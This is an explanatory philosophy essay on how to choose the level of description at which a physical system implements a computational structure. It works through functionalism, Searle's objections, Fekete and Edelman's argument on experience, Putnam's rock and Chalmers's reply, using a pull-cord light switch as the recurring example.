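# Choosing the level of description at which a physical system has a computational structure

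## What it means to say that a physical system has a computational structure

A physical system has a computational structure if its states, and the changes from one state to the next, correspond to the states and rules of some abstract machine. Calculators and desktop computers have such a structure by design. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that brains have one too, and some of them hold that having a mind consists in having the right computational structure. Anyone who holds this view needs a way to determine at which scale, and over what stretches of time, the structure that matters for a mind lies, because matter is organised at many scales at once. A brain, for example, contains networks of nerve cells, and the cells contain molecules.

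### A pull-cord switch

Mathematicians can study computation without considering what a machine is made of. This leaves open how a concrete object can perform an operation that only an abstract formalism defines, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the "problem of computational implementation".

A ceiling light switch with a pull cord is enough to show what an answer must contain. One pull turns the lamp on and the next turns it off. Suppose that each pull rotates a wheel inside the switch by a quarter turn, so that the wheel has four resting positions. A metal contact closes the circuit in the first and third positions, and the circuit stays open in the second and fourth.

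The switch has a simple *formal structure*, which is a set of abstract states and rules for moving between them, described without reference to any material. A *state* is one of the conditions that the rules distinguish, and a *transition* is a change from one state to another. The switch has two states, ON and OFF, and one input, a pull. A pull changes ON to OFF and OFF to ON, and without a pull the state stays the same. The effect of a pull depends on the present state, so the same pull turns the lamp on at one time and off at another.

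A *mapping* is the rule that assigns physical states to abstract ones. Here it assigns every condition with the contact closed to ON and every condition with the contact open to OFF. These conditions can differ in how hard the contact presses and how warm the brass is. Physical descriptions usually allow a continuum of states and computational descriptions at most a countable number, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers commonly sort the physical states into classes and map each class to one abstract state. Treating many fine-grained states as one is called *coarse-graining*.

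*Implementation* is the physical system's side of the bargain: its states and transitions must correspond to the abstract ones. Write *p* for a physical state, *i* for an input, *T(p, i)* for the physical state that follows, *f* for the mapping and *δ* for the abstract rule. The switch implements the two-state structure if

*f(T(p, i)) = δ(f(p), i)*

for every physical state that the mapping covers and every input. One can let the switch run and then translate the result, or translate first and then apply the rule, and both routes must end in the same place. With the wheel in its first position the mapping gives ON, and the rule says that a pull leads from ON to OFF. By the other route, the pull turns the wheel to its second position, the contact opens, and the mapping gives OFF. The "every" in the condition is there for a reason: if a mapping had to fit only one stretch of history, a rock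 warming in the morning sun could pass for a machine that alternates between 0 and 1.

A physical system doesn't implement a computational structure just because a computer can model it. Scientists write programs that simulate rivers and planetary systems, but it doesn't follow that a river computes anything. Accounts of computation disagree about how many objects do compute. On several current accounts, every physical system implements at least some computation. If those accounts are right, having a computational structure doesn't set a brain apart from other physical systems, and the interesting question is which structures it has.

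### The functionalist claim

A transistor circuit that changes state at each electrical pulse could replace the brass wheel, and so could an attendant who hears a bell and works the lamp by hand. The mapping would change, because it would assign voltages or the attendant's postures to ON and OFF, but the formal structure would stay the same. Different physical states can realize the same abstract state, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*.

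In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam applied the idea to minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain depends on its role in the system it belongs to, not on its internal constitution. On a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a wish to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. If the firing of certain nerve fibres plays that role in humans, humans feel pain when those fibres fire. A silicon creature whose internal states played the same role would also feel pain. The rival identity thesis equates each type of mental state with a type of neural state, so it seems to rule out pain in the silicon creature, however closely its organisation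 resembles ours.

In his early version, Putnam took the comparison with machines literally. A mind has a table of instructions of the form "in state *S* with input *I*, go to state *S′* and produce output *O*", and its mental states are the states in the table. The switch has such a table with two lines. For minds, Putnam preferred tables in which the state and input determine only the probability of each next state. Most later functionalists gave up the single table because each state in it is a state of the whole system, whereas a person has many beliefs and pains at the same time. They define mental states together, by the causal relations that a whole psychological theory ascribes to them. The computational form of the idea survives in a slogan that the philosopher John Searle attacks in his address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*: "the mind is to the brain as the program is to the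 hardware."

Functionalism has always had opponents, and by 1988 Putnam himself had come to doubt the machine version. Functionalists also face a difficulty that identity theorists can partly avoid. An identity theorist can identify a mental state with a kind of material, such as a type of nerve fibre, but a functionalist must identify it with an organisation and specify which one, since the same piece of matter has several.

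### Three senses of "level"

"Level" has many uses, so the reply that the right organisation is the one at the right level needs clarifying. In *Levels* (2015), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposes three questions for anyone who relies on the word: what kinds of item they are sorting into levels, what puts two items at different levels, and what puts two items at the same level.

The levels in David Marr's *Vision* (1982) are descriptions. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, goes through Marr's main example, a cash register. The first description states what the machine computes and why: it adds, because a shop has to total charges. The second gives the procedure, including whether the machine represents numbers in Arabic or Roman notation. The third describes the hardware that carries out the procedure. Many procedures can compute a given sum, and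 many materials can carry out a given procedure, so Marr thought the three descriptions were only "loosely related". All three describe the same whole, as Povich and Craver put it in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, so going from the first to the third does not mean going from large things to small ones.

A system's surroundings can change Marr's first description of it while the other two stay the same. Craver gives the example of a device that subtracts. If its inputs are the logarithms of two numbers, the device divides those numbers without any internal change, because the difference between their logarithms is the logarithm of their quotient.

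*Levels of organisation* sort pieces of matter and what they do. The usual picture of the nervous system has levels that run from molecules, at a ten-billionth of a metre, to the whole system, at about a metre. Each level is a scale of size and duration at which matter forms units that behave regularly. The philosopher William Wimsatt conjectured that regularity peaks at certain sizes and falls off between them. Craver objects that nobody has tested this and that causes routinely cross scales. For example, a planet draws molecules into its atmosphere, and a five-millimetre louse fastens itself to a thirteen-metre whale.

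Craver's own proposal keeps the hierarchy of levels, but only within a single mechanism. One thing's activity is at a lower *mechanistic level* than another's if the first activity is a working part of the second, as the turning of the wheel is a working part of the switching. Things at lower levels are therefore usually smaller and faster, because parts are no bigger than their wholes and brief activities make up longer ones. Povich and Craver say that it makes no sense to ask whether a hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, is at a higher or lower level than a horse. Even within one mechanism, two parts are at the same level only in the sense that neither is a component of the other, and they see no deep significance in that.

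The claim that "the structure lies at the neural level" has no clear meaning until the speaker specifies the whole, what it is doing, and which parts it has. Craver points out that one thing can be divided into parts in many ways, depending on what an investigator wants to explain. Camillo Golgi, who stained nerve cells to see their shapes, would list a cell's gross anatomical features, while Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who studied the electrical impulse, would list membranes and ionic conductances, and neither list would be wrong. Research on memory can start from a public activity, such as an animal learning its way through a maze, and then search for the working parts. The study of minds is more difficult when the thing to be explained is an experience, because the starting point is itself in dispute.

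*Grain* is how finely a description divides a system's parts, their states and time. It can vary while the level of organisation stays the same. For example, one can describe a nerve cell as firing or silent, or give its voltage to the millivolt, and the unit is still the cell. The grain of time can vary too. A metal contact usually bounces as it closes, making and breaking the circuit several times within a few milliseconds. A record with one entry per pull of the switch reads "off, on", while one with an entry per millisecond also shows the bounces in between.

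The question about minds concerns levels of organisation and grain. A mapping from a physical system to a computation depends on which units are treated as parts, how many of their states are distinguished, and how often those states are sampled. Marr's scheme is relevant in one respect, since the formal structure that interests a functionalist resembles his description of the procedure. However, the scheme does not determine which physical units to examine for that procedure, because one can ask Marr's questions about a whole brain, a network or a single cell.

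### Observer-relative and intrinsic properties

Searle thinks the search for the right structure is hopeless. Computation consists of operations on symbols, and in his view nothing in physics makes a physical state a symbol; someone has to treat it as one. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (Endicott 1996) quotes him as writing that such states "do not even exist except in the eyes of the beholder". In *The New York Review of Books*, Searle grants that one can describe a brain, like just about anything, in computational terms, but he sees no clear sense in which a brain is "intrinsically" a digital computer.

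A property is *observer-relative* if it holds only under a description that someone chooses to apply. Reading ON as "1" and OFF as "0" is observer-relative, since an engineer could adopt the opposite convention without changing anything physical. "Intrinsic" is harder to define. Endicott complains of an "exasperating proliferation" of meanings in Searle and separates three: fixed by lower-level properties, definable in physical terms, and real as opposed to "as if". The sense needed here is close to the third. A structure is intrinsic to a system if the system has it because of facts about the system, whoever describes it.

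Metaphysicians often use the word "intrinsic" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) quotes David Lewis as saying that a thing has its intrinsic properties in virtue of how that thing itself is, "and nothing else". Any perfect duplicate would share them. Mass is intrinsic in this sense, but weight is not, because it depends on how a thing interacts with its surroundings. Being an uncle and being six metres from a rhododendron are not intrinsic either. But none of these extrinsic properties depends on an observer. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, for example, even if no one ever tells him.

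The switch shows that the two senses differ. A perfect duplicate in a drawer, without any wires, still steps through four positions when someone tugs the cord, but it controls no lamp. Controlling a lamp is therefore extrinsic in the strict sense, but it is still a fact that the original switch controls one. A property can also involve relations without being extrinsic. Having longer legs than arms depends only on how parts of one body compare, and a formal structure may likewise consist wholly of relations among a system's own states.

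So a mind's structure might depend on the body, or on what reaches the senses, without depending on anybody's description. Searle's contrast tends to hide this possibility. In 2012, the cognitive scientists Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman argued that the system itself must determine the level of description, because its mental life cannot be up to an external observer. This is a reason to reject dependence on an observer, but it does not by itself rule out dependence on the system's surroundings.

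### Several structures in one object

Searle attributes to computational psychologists the view that only the lowest level is real, which might settle the choice of level. Endicott replies that they typically believe the upper levels are just as real and *supervene* on the lower, meaning that nothing can change at an upper level without some change at a lower one. The contact cannot open unless the wheel turns, and the wheel cannot turn unless its atoms move. If this view is right, we cannot dismiss the upper levels as unreal, but we are left with too many candidates.

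At the level of the contact, the switch has two states and returns to its starting state after two pulls. At the level of the wheel, it has four states and needs four pulls. At the level of atoms, it has no cycle, because every pull wears away a trace of brass and the switch never returns exactly to an earlier state. Computers can also be described at several levels. Chirimuuta takes from Dana Ballard the example of a Python program, whose terms unpack into assembly language and then into machine code, while the programmer need only think about the Python. Ballard believes that the brain has comparable layers. Chirimuuta doubts that this can be taken for granted, because people designed the tidy layers of a computer. The same doubt applies to the switch, because its makers meant it to turn a lamp on and off. That purpose gives some reason to call it a two-state device, but nobody designed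 a brain with a favoured description in mind.

Suppose, absurdly, that each state of the switch came with its own feeling. After two pulls, the two-state structure is back in its starting state, so the switch should feel what it felt at the start. But the four-state structure is only halfway through its cycle, which implies that the switch should feel something else. The same switch has both structures, and the claim that feeling depends on structure gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

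## Why an observer's choice of level cannot settle what a system experiences

With a real switch, the surplus of structures does no harm. An electrician can treat it as a two-state device, a mechanic who repairs the wheel can treat it as a four-state one, and each uses the description that suits the job. Fekete and Edelman argue that nobody can choose in this way once someone claims that the structure is a mind. They made the argument in *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012), a chapter on whether machines could be conscious. It has three premises and a conclusion:

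1. Whether a system has experiences, and what they are like, depends only on its formal structure and not on its material.
2. Matter has organisation at many levels of space and time, so a single system offers many formal structures.
3. What a system experiences does not depend on who describes it.
4. So something about the system itself must single out the structure that its experience consists in.

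Fekete and Edelman take premise 1 from the proponents of machine consciousness and ask what else those proponents must accept. They are not hostile to the premise, and in *I am what I am* (Edelman and Fekete, 2013) they describe computation in dynamical systems as the right framework for explaining the mind. A dynamical system is one whose state changes over time according to a rule.

Premise 2 is the least controversial. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, considers a body of roughly 10²⁴ atoms. A full description at the atomic level takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, which give the position and velocity of every atom. This description usually treats atoms as if they had no parts, because the interactions inside an atom occur at a very different energy from the interactions between atoms. Physicists therefore have at least two workable descriptions of the same body below the level of neurons.

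The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and surgery shows why that premise is hard to give up. According to *System, Subsystem, Hive* (Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman, 2016), about one patient in a thousand has some experience of an operation despite the anaesthetic, and the experience can be vivid and traumatic. To prevent this, anaesthetists often use a monitor that turns the brain's electrical activity into a score from 0 to 100, where 40 to 60 is supposed to mean that the patient is unconscious. If the manufacturer changed the formula, some patients would get a different score, but no patient would feel more or less pain because of it.

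If a mind existed only under someone's description, there would also be a threat of regress, because the describer would need a mind too, which would exist only under another person's description, and so on. Allowing mindless describers, such as a program that prints descriptions of brains, would stop the regress. But a patient's pain would then depend on which program happened to be running, which is no more plausible than its depending on an observer.

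For most of what cognitive scientists study, they can choose a level of description by checking which details affect behaviour. For instance, a scientist explaining how an animal guides its movements by sight can leave out the slower changes in a neuron's voltage if only the timing of its impulses carries information that affects the behaviour. Edelman and Fekete point out that this method doesn't carry over to experience, because a difference that matters to the scientist's explanation might make no difference to what the animal feels, and a difference the explanation leaves out might change what it feels. The philosopher Oron Shagrir holds that being a computer is a matter of perspective and still supports computational brain science. This position is much easier to hold if computation is a tool for explaining behaviour than if a particular computation is supposed to be somebody's pain.

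Premises 1 to 3 imply that no observer settles which of a system's structures carry experience, but they do not imply that only one structure does; several or all of them could. To reach the conclusion Fekete and Edelman intend, we have to add that a normal brain has one stream of experience at a time.

### What the right description must be like

Fekete and Edelman want the system to single out a description that is unique, intrinsic and the most fundamental one available.

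Without *uniqueness*, the theory predicts too many experiences. If two computational models fit a brain equally well, and having a computational structure is enough to have the corresponding experience, the brain should have both experiences at once. The imagined feelings of the switch raise the same problem.

A camera chip illustrates the requirement that the description be *intrinsic*. Edelman and Fekete borrow this example from the neuroscientists David Balduzzi and Giulio Tononi. Suppose the chip has a million light sensors, each either on or off. Taken as a whole, it has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and a photographer who looks at the finished picture treats it as a whole. But the sensors do not affect one another, so apart from the photographer there are only a million separate devices with two states each. A theory that ascribed a rich visual experience to the chip because of its vast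 number of joint states would make that experience depend on someone looking at the picture as a whole.

A description can meet one of these demands and fail the other. The two-state and four-state structures of the switch are both intrinsic, since the contact and the wheel behave the same way regardless of who is watching, but neither is unique. Conversely, if a standards committee issued one official description for each device, every device would have a unique description, but that uniqueness would come from the committee's decision and not from the device.

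The demand for the *most fundamental* description is harder to interpret. One can derive the two-state description of the switch from the four-state one, but not the reverse. If experience went with the two-state structure, we would want an explanation of why the finer structure didn't matter. Taken literally, however, the demand requires a description in terms of whatever physics treats as basic, below the level of neurons and molecules. At that level a brain and a silicon copy have very little structure in common, so the functionalist would have to give up the idea that different materials can support the same mind.

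Edelman and Fekete suggest a limit to how fine a description must be to capture what a system experiences. Quarks can move about inside the nuclei of a piece of iron without affecting how the iron behaves at the level of the nucleus or above. The enormous energy needed to split a stable nucleus is evidence of how well insulated the two levels are from each other. They add that all the evidence suggests experience is affected by levels from the atom upwards, so what happens inside the nucleus is irrelevant to it. On this interpretation, the most fundamental description is the one at the finest level that affects experience, which need not be the finest level in physics.

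This is a good example of a fact about matter, rather than about anyone's interests, ruling out a level. It doesn't rule out much, as Edelman and Fekete acknowledge. Nerve impulses, slower voltage changes, chemical diffusion and cell metabolism all lie above that level, and nothing comparable insulates them from one another.

### A mind for every neuron

Fekete and Edelman support the demand for uniqueness with an argument about single neurons. Suppose a brain has *N* neurons and could lose any one of them without its owner noticing. The remaining *N* − 1 neurons would then be enough for the experience. The intact brain already contains *N* such groups, one for each neuron that could be left out. If having the right structure is all it takes to have a mind, the brain houses at least *N* minds, which for a human brain means tens of billions. A brain with five neurons would contain five groups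 of four, and if it could spare any two neurons, it would also contain ten groups of three.

Two steps in the argument are questionable. First, a person's failure to notice the loss of a neuron doesn't prove that their experience stays exactly the same, since the change might be too small to notice. Second, the argument assumes that being part of something larger makes no difference to whether a group of neurons has a mind. A group that has lost a neuron is in a different situation from the same group in an intact brain, where it still receives signals from that neuron.

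In their 2013 sequel, Edelman and Fekete themselves deny that a self contains *N* selves. They write that the smaller selves are an arbitrary imposition from outside, because each neuron contributes to the behaviour of the whole for as long as it is connected. They compare the brain with a dancer. When someone dances, her right arm dances too, although the arm could not dance on its own. But the comparison fails because, by hypothesis, the group of *N* − 1 neurons could have the experience without the missing one.

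Three years later, Fekete and colleagues offered a test for when a collection of parts is really one system. They start with a property that some theory connects with experience, and call its value φ. They then divide the system *S* into a part *s* and the rest, let each run without the other, and compare φ(*s*) + φ(rest) with φ(*S*). If the two values differ for every possible division, the parts produce the property only together. If *S* is also not part of a larger system that meets the same condition, they call the property *systemic*, and *S* counts as one system regardless of who describes it.

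Spare neurons are a problem for this test. If losing a neuron left φ unchanged, and the neuron on its own had a value of zero, the sum would equal φ(*S*) and the neuron would not count as a working part of the system. So every loss must change the property at least slightly, even when the person notices nothing. That may well be true of brains, but it is an extra assumption. Fekete and colleagues say they cannot yet give an example of a system that provably has a systemic property.

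Another reply is that the *N* groups exist but may not count as *N* separate minds. A cat with a thousand loose hairs contains a thousand cat-shaped lumps of matter, each missing a different hair. We still say there is one cat, because we count things that overlap almost completely as one. Philosophers call this the problem of the many. The *N* groups of neurons overlap in the same way, since any two of them share all but one neuron from each, so perhaps they amount to one mind with slightly vague boundaries.

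An idea from Cochrane (2020) could strengthen the reply. Cochrane considers brains joined by a neural connection and suggests that two subjects might share a single experience, with the very same occurrence belonging to both. If that is possible, the number of experiences need not match the number of subjects. A headache in a brain with *N* overlapping subjects could then be one headache that belongs to all of them, rather than billions of separate pains.

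I think this reply considerably weakens the argument about neurons, though it has limits even there. Groups that differ by one neuron are nearly the same, but if we keep removing neurons, we eventually reach groups that have little in common with the whole brain.

The reply does not help with levels. A description in terms of neurons and one in terms of molecules can cover exactly the same matter but give it different structures, so by premise 1 the experiences should differ too. Even if we can count two nearly identical pains as one, we can't do the same with a feeling that has returned to its starting point and one that is only halfway there.

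### Searle's use of the same premise

Searle is as sure as Fekete and Edelman that experience does not depend on an observer, and he uses this to reject premise 1. He made two arguments in his 1990 address and repeated them in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*.

One of Searle's objections is that the textbook definition of computation counts too many things as computers. On that definition, he argues, anything we can describe in terms of 0s and 1s is a digital computer. The wall behind him is therefore running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same form as the program. Putnam had already used a theorem to argue for a similar conclusion. Searle doesn't rely on this objection, because he thinks a stricter definition that required causal relations among the program's states could probably exclude the wall.

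The argument he considers deeper would hold even under a stricter definition. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, he writes, but nothing functions as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one. Similarly, we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same form as a text-editing program. Calling that pattern a computation would go beyond the discovery by assigning the events a meaning or a role.

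Cognitive scientists often reply that they can break an intelligent operation down into steps that require no intelligence. A machine multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, adds by manipulating binary digits, and at the lowest level only flips a 0 to a 1 or back. Searle answers that someone must still treat the voltages at that level as 0s and 1s. The user of an ordinary computer does this, but a brain has no user to do it.

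Searle concedes that we can discover patterns in physical systems, and this matters more here than his denial that we can discover computation in them. If we can discover a pattern of states and transitions in a brain, a functionalist can identify the mind with that pattern and stop calling it a computation. Searle anticipates this move and replies that a physical state is computational only relative to an assigned role. His reply is a reason not to call the pattern computational, but it doesn't show that the pattern depends on an observer. For example, the wheel in the switch goes through its four positions whether or not anyone assigns them a role.

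Fekete and colleagues point out that every quantitative physical theory relies on the idea that a real system implements a set of equations, and that physicists don't regard this as a matter of interpretation. Some notion of implementation must therefore be acceptable, and the task is to find out what goes wrong when it is applied to experience.

Searle, Fekete and Edelman all accept that a structure cannot be an experience if it exists only relative to an observer. Searle believes that all computational structure depends on an observer in this way, and concludes that experience is not computational. Fekete and Edelman keep the computational view but restrict it to structures that a system has regardless of who describes it. After analysing a digital computer that simulates a network of neurons, they conclude that if any machine could be conscious, it would have to be an analog system that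 changes continuously in time and interacts with its surroundings. They therefore agree with Searle that a digital computer has no experiences, but for a different reason.

Searle holds instead that specific neurobiological processes cause consciousness. This removes the worry that an observer might have to choose the structure, but he still has to say which processes these are. The candidates again range from chemical reactions in single cells to the activity of large networks. He also gives up the functionalist's simple explanation of how a silicon creature could feel pain.

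His position would gain support if nothing in the brain could single out one structure. Hemmo and Shenker argue in *Is the mind in the brain in contemporary computational neuroscience?* that, at least within the computational theory of the mind, the physics of the brain cannot settle which of several computations the brain performs. If they are right, premises 1 to 3 require something that the brain's physics cannot provide, and a defender of premise 1 would have to look beyond the brain or give up the premise.

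### Two readings of "determined by the system"

Fekete and Edelman's phrase "determined by the system itself" is ambiguous. It can mean that facts about the system fix the structure, as the arrangement of atoms in a salt crystal fixes the crystal's symmetry. The crystal is symmetrical without having to describe itself or do anything else. The phrase can also mean that the system interprets its own states, in place of an outside observer.

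Edelman and Fekete sometimes encourage the stronger reading. They write that a dynamical system computes its future from its past and from outside influences, and so "by definition serves as its own interpreter". If that is enough to make a system an interpreter, the pull-cord switch is one too, because its present position and the next pull determine its next position. The switch would also interpret itself at every level, since the state of the contact leads to the next state of the contact, and the position of the wheel leads to the next position of the wheel. Self-interpretation in this sense is too common to favour one level over another.

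A richer kind of self-interpretation would need a process inside the system that sorts the system's states, for example by treating two slightly different voltages as the same signal. But that process has physical states of its own, which we can also group in many ways, so we would have to ask what determines the right grouping. This is close to Searle's complaint about the missing user.

Premise 3 supports only the weaker reading. It rules out a choice made by an outside observer, and facts about the system are enough to rule that out, even if the system never represents those facts to itself. Fekete and colleagues similarly note that a property can be independent of every external point of view without having any first-person aspect. They think the private character of experience can arise only from properties that are intrinsic in this way, which makes such properties necessary for experience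 but not sufficient.

### Accepting several minds

Someone who finds no unique structure can keep premises 1 to 3 and give up the assumption that a brain has only one stream of experience. On this view, a brain with suitable structures at several levels has several minds.

A leading defence of computationalism seems to allow one physical system to have two minds. Chalmers holds that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind, and he has a theory of what implementation is. Shagrir argues in *Can a brain possess two minds?* that this theory is consistent with physical systems that have two different, entire minds without violating the laws of nature. Changing the theory may not avoid the result. Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that the other available theories of implementation also allow one system to implement different complex automata at the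 same time.

Shagrir treats this as a problem for Chalmers, partly because it would limit what we can know about minds. Two minds that shared one brain would also share the same speech and behaviour. If the person said "I feel fine", the sentence could be true of one mind and false of the other, and we could not tell from the person's behaviour which mind it was about. Similarly, an anaesthetist could not tell whether a drug that made one mind unconscious had left the other in pain.

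He also argues that the result undermines the assumption that the mental supervenes on the physical, since the two minds would differ despite having the same brain. A defender of supervenience could reply that the brain's complete physical state still determines its whole set of minds, so two physically identical brains would have identical sets. This reply would preserve a form of supervenience while giving up the familiar assumption that one living brain has one mental life.

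Fekete and colleagues reject the proliferation of minds as unparsimonious and contrary to all our intuitions and data, which suggest that consciousness occurs only in single, indivisible minds. The appeal to data is weaker than it seems, because the evidence about how many minds a person has comes from what people say and do, and it would be the same if two minds shared all of that behaviour. Parsimony is the better objection, but it counts against extra minds only if some theory explains experience equally well without them.

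### Denying that there is always an answer

Daniel Dennett offers a different solution. Premise 3 combines the claim that no observer's choice settles what a system experiences with the claim that there is always a fact about what it experiences. One can accept the first claim and deny the second. Then nothing needs to single out a structure in every case, because sometimes there is no fact about what the system experiences.

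In *Real Patterns*, which is about beliefs and desires, Dennett (1991) calls a pattern real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off by a simple rule about their neighbours. Some clusters of cells keep their shape as they drift across the grid, and tracking them takes far fewer bits than recording every cell at every step. Whether a shorter description exists is a mathematical fact, so an observer does not merely invent such patterns.

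However, the same data can contain more than one pattern. Two people might each find a different pattern, dismiss whatever doesn't fit it as noise, and still make good predictions. Dennett applies this to people's beliefs, arguing that if two accounts of what someone believes made equally good sense of everything she did, no deeper fact would decide between them. By the same standard, the two-state and four-state structures of the switch are both real patterns, and it is a mistake to ask which is the true one.

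In *Consciousness Explained*, published in the same year, Dennett made a comparable claim about experience. When a red spot and then a green spot flash in quick succession at nearby places, people report a single moving spot that changes colour on the way. Perhaps the brain waited for the green spot before it produced the experience of movement, or perhaps people saw two separate flashes and misremembered them an instant later. Dennett thought that no fact distinguishes these two explanations.

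This is plausible for events that last a fraction of a second, and perhaps for a patient drifting off under anaesthetic, but it is far harder to believe of someone awake and in severe pain. If one description of her brain had the structure of agony and another had the structure of calm, it would be absurd to say only that both were real patterns. Dennett could reply that such cases never arise, because every good description of a person in agony will have the structure of agony. But that is a substantial claim about how structures at different levels are related, and a functionalist who relied on it would have to show that it is true.

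## Stating the mapping, the boundary and the operating conditions

A claim that a brain has a particular formal structure must be definite enough to be false before anyone can ask whether that structure is at the right level. In 1988 Hilary Putnam showed how easily such claims can be true of everything. To avoid this result, anyone making such a claim must specify which physical states count as which abstract states, where the system ends, and what conditions must hold around it while it runs.

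### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam set out to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A *finite automaton* is a formal structure with a finite number of states.

An automaton has two states, A and B, and each leads to the other, so in four steps it goes through A, B, A, B. In each of the four minutes after noon, a rock passes through a range of exact physical conditions, and we can call these ranges *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄. Putnam argues that the ranges never overlap, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching the rock and leaves it at each moment in a condition it has not been in before. If we define A as "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and B as "*r*₂ or *r*₄", then the rock went through A, B, A, B between 12:00 and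 12:04.

The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. The same four minutes give the sequence A, B, C, A if A is "*r*₁ or *r*₄", B is *r*₂ and C is *r*₃. If going through the states of the right automaton is enough to have a mind, the rock has a mind, and so does nearly everything else. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind.

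The "or" in "*r*₁ or *r*₃" is not enough to rule it out as a real state, since we accept the ON state of the pull-cord switch, which is also "first or third position". Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude such combinations. The line would have to be objective if whether a system has a mind is an objective matter. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change with time, because each range is just a set of physical conditions, and Putnam uses the clock only to pick them out.

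The difference between the rock and the switch appears when we intervene. If we turn the switch's wheel by hand to its third position and pull the cord, the lamp goes off, just as it does from the first position. If we could put the rock back into one of the conditions in *r*₃ on a colder day, we would have no reason to expect it to move into *r*₂ or *r*₄.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers bases his reply on this difference. A system implements an automaton only if every state that maps to A would lead to a state that maps to B, however the system reached the first state. He calls such statements *strong conditionals*. They are counterfactual, so they cover what the system would have done as well as what it did.

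The rock fails in two ways. Its actual transitions were unreliable, since a cloud passing at 12:01 could have left it in a condition outside all four ranges. Putnam did try to show that each state determined the next, but his proof assumes complete information about the rock's surroundings during the later minutes too. The rock also has nothing that corresponds to states the run never reached. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, each of which leads back to itself. Putnam's mapping assigns no physical condition to either. The rock matches only a *trace*, the list of states from a single run.

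Putnam anticipated an objection about counterfactuals and replied that whether a counterfactual is true depends on which imagined situations are most similar to the actual one, which is vaguer than the notion we are trying to explain. Chalmers answers that his conditionals do not depend on similarity. They resemble the law of gravity, which holds for any two masses in any circumstances and would not be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

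Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, defend the same reply against a newer example, in which the same voltage curve can be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as a series of stock prices. They grant that a single curve does not determine which computation is happening, but argue that a real mechanism has an organised space of curves it could have produced, and that most readings do not fit that space.

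Some doubt that counterfactuals can play this role. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full theorem and defends the weaker result that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running its program. This is still awkward for a functionalist who believes that a headache depends only on what actually happens in the brain while it lasts. Chalmers mentions a related argument by Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in a part of the system that is idle at the time makes some counterfactuals false, but it is hard to believe that this would change the system's experience.

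Chalmers defers discussion of Maudlin's argument. He thinks a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as a person without being a cognitive system, because cognition requires being able to respond in more than one way. This is convincing about cognition, but less so about what someone feels at a given moment. Still, functionalists have little choice but to apply the same requirement to experience, because if going through the right sequence of states were enough, the rock would have experiences.

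### A clock and a dial

Counterfactuals turn out to be necessary but not sufficient, and Chalmers gives the counterexample himself. Let the rock contain a *clock*, by which he means any part that steps reliably through a series of different states, whatever the surroundings do. Let it also contain a *dial*, a part that stays at whatever setting it is put to. Scratches on the surface will serve as a dial. The automaton is the one with four states, in which A and B alternate while C and D persist. The mapping is as follows:

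| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A | B |
| **Dial at 2** | C | C | C | C |
| **Dial at 3** | D | D | D | D |

In the actual run, the dial is set to 1, so the rock goes through A, B, A, B. If someone had moved the dial to 2, the rock would have been in C and stayed there. Every strong conditional is true, provided the clock never runs out of states. But the rock supplies only a clock and some scratches, and the person who filled in the table supplied the rest of the computational structure.

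This trick works because an automaton without inputs has so little structure. Each starting state leads through a single sequence of states into a loop. Inputs allow the sequence to branch, which makes the task harder, but the trick still works if the system keeps a log of every input it has received. The log is in a different state after each possible history, so the person drawing up the table can assign each history the state the automaton would have reached.

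Chalmers illustrates this with two machines that print 0 whatever number someone enters. The first does nothing else, while the second checks whether the number is prime before printing 0. With a log and a dial added, the first machine implements the second, although it never checks whether a number is prime. Functionalism would then imply that any two people disposed to behave alike would have the same mind, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

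### Separate parts for separate states

Chalmers's remedy is for a theory of mind to use a different kind of formal structure, the *combinatorial-state automaton*. Each of its states is a list of values, one for each component, and its rules give every component's next value from the current values of the components and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system. Chalmers worked out this account in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which dates from 1993, and he published the relevant section in 1994.

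We can rewrite the four-state automaton in this form using two cells, left and right, that each hold 0 or 1 and swap values at every step. Then 01 becomes 10 and 10 becomes 01, while 00 and 11 stay as they are. So A corresponds to 01, B to 10, C to 00 and D to 11.

The clock and the dial cannot implement this version. If the dial stands for the right cell, that cell can never change, although it must change when 01 becomes 10. We could give each region its own clock and dial, but then the left region's next state would depend only on the left region, while the rule makes it depend on the right. In an implementation, altering only the right cell would alter the left cell one step later. To implement an automaton with billions of components, a physical system must satisfy a vast number of such requirements, and hardly any does.

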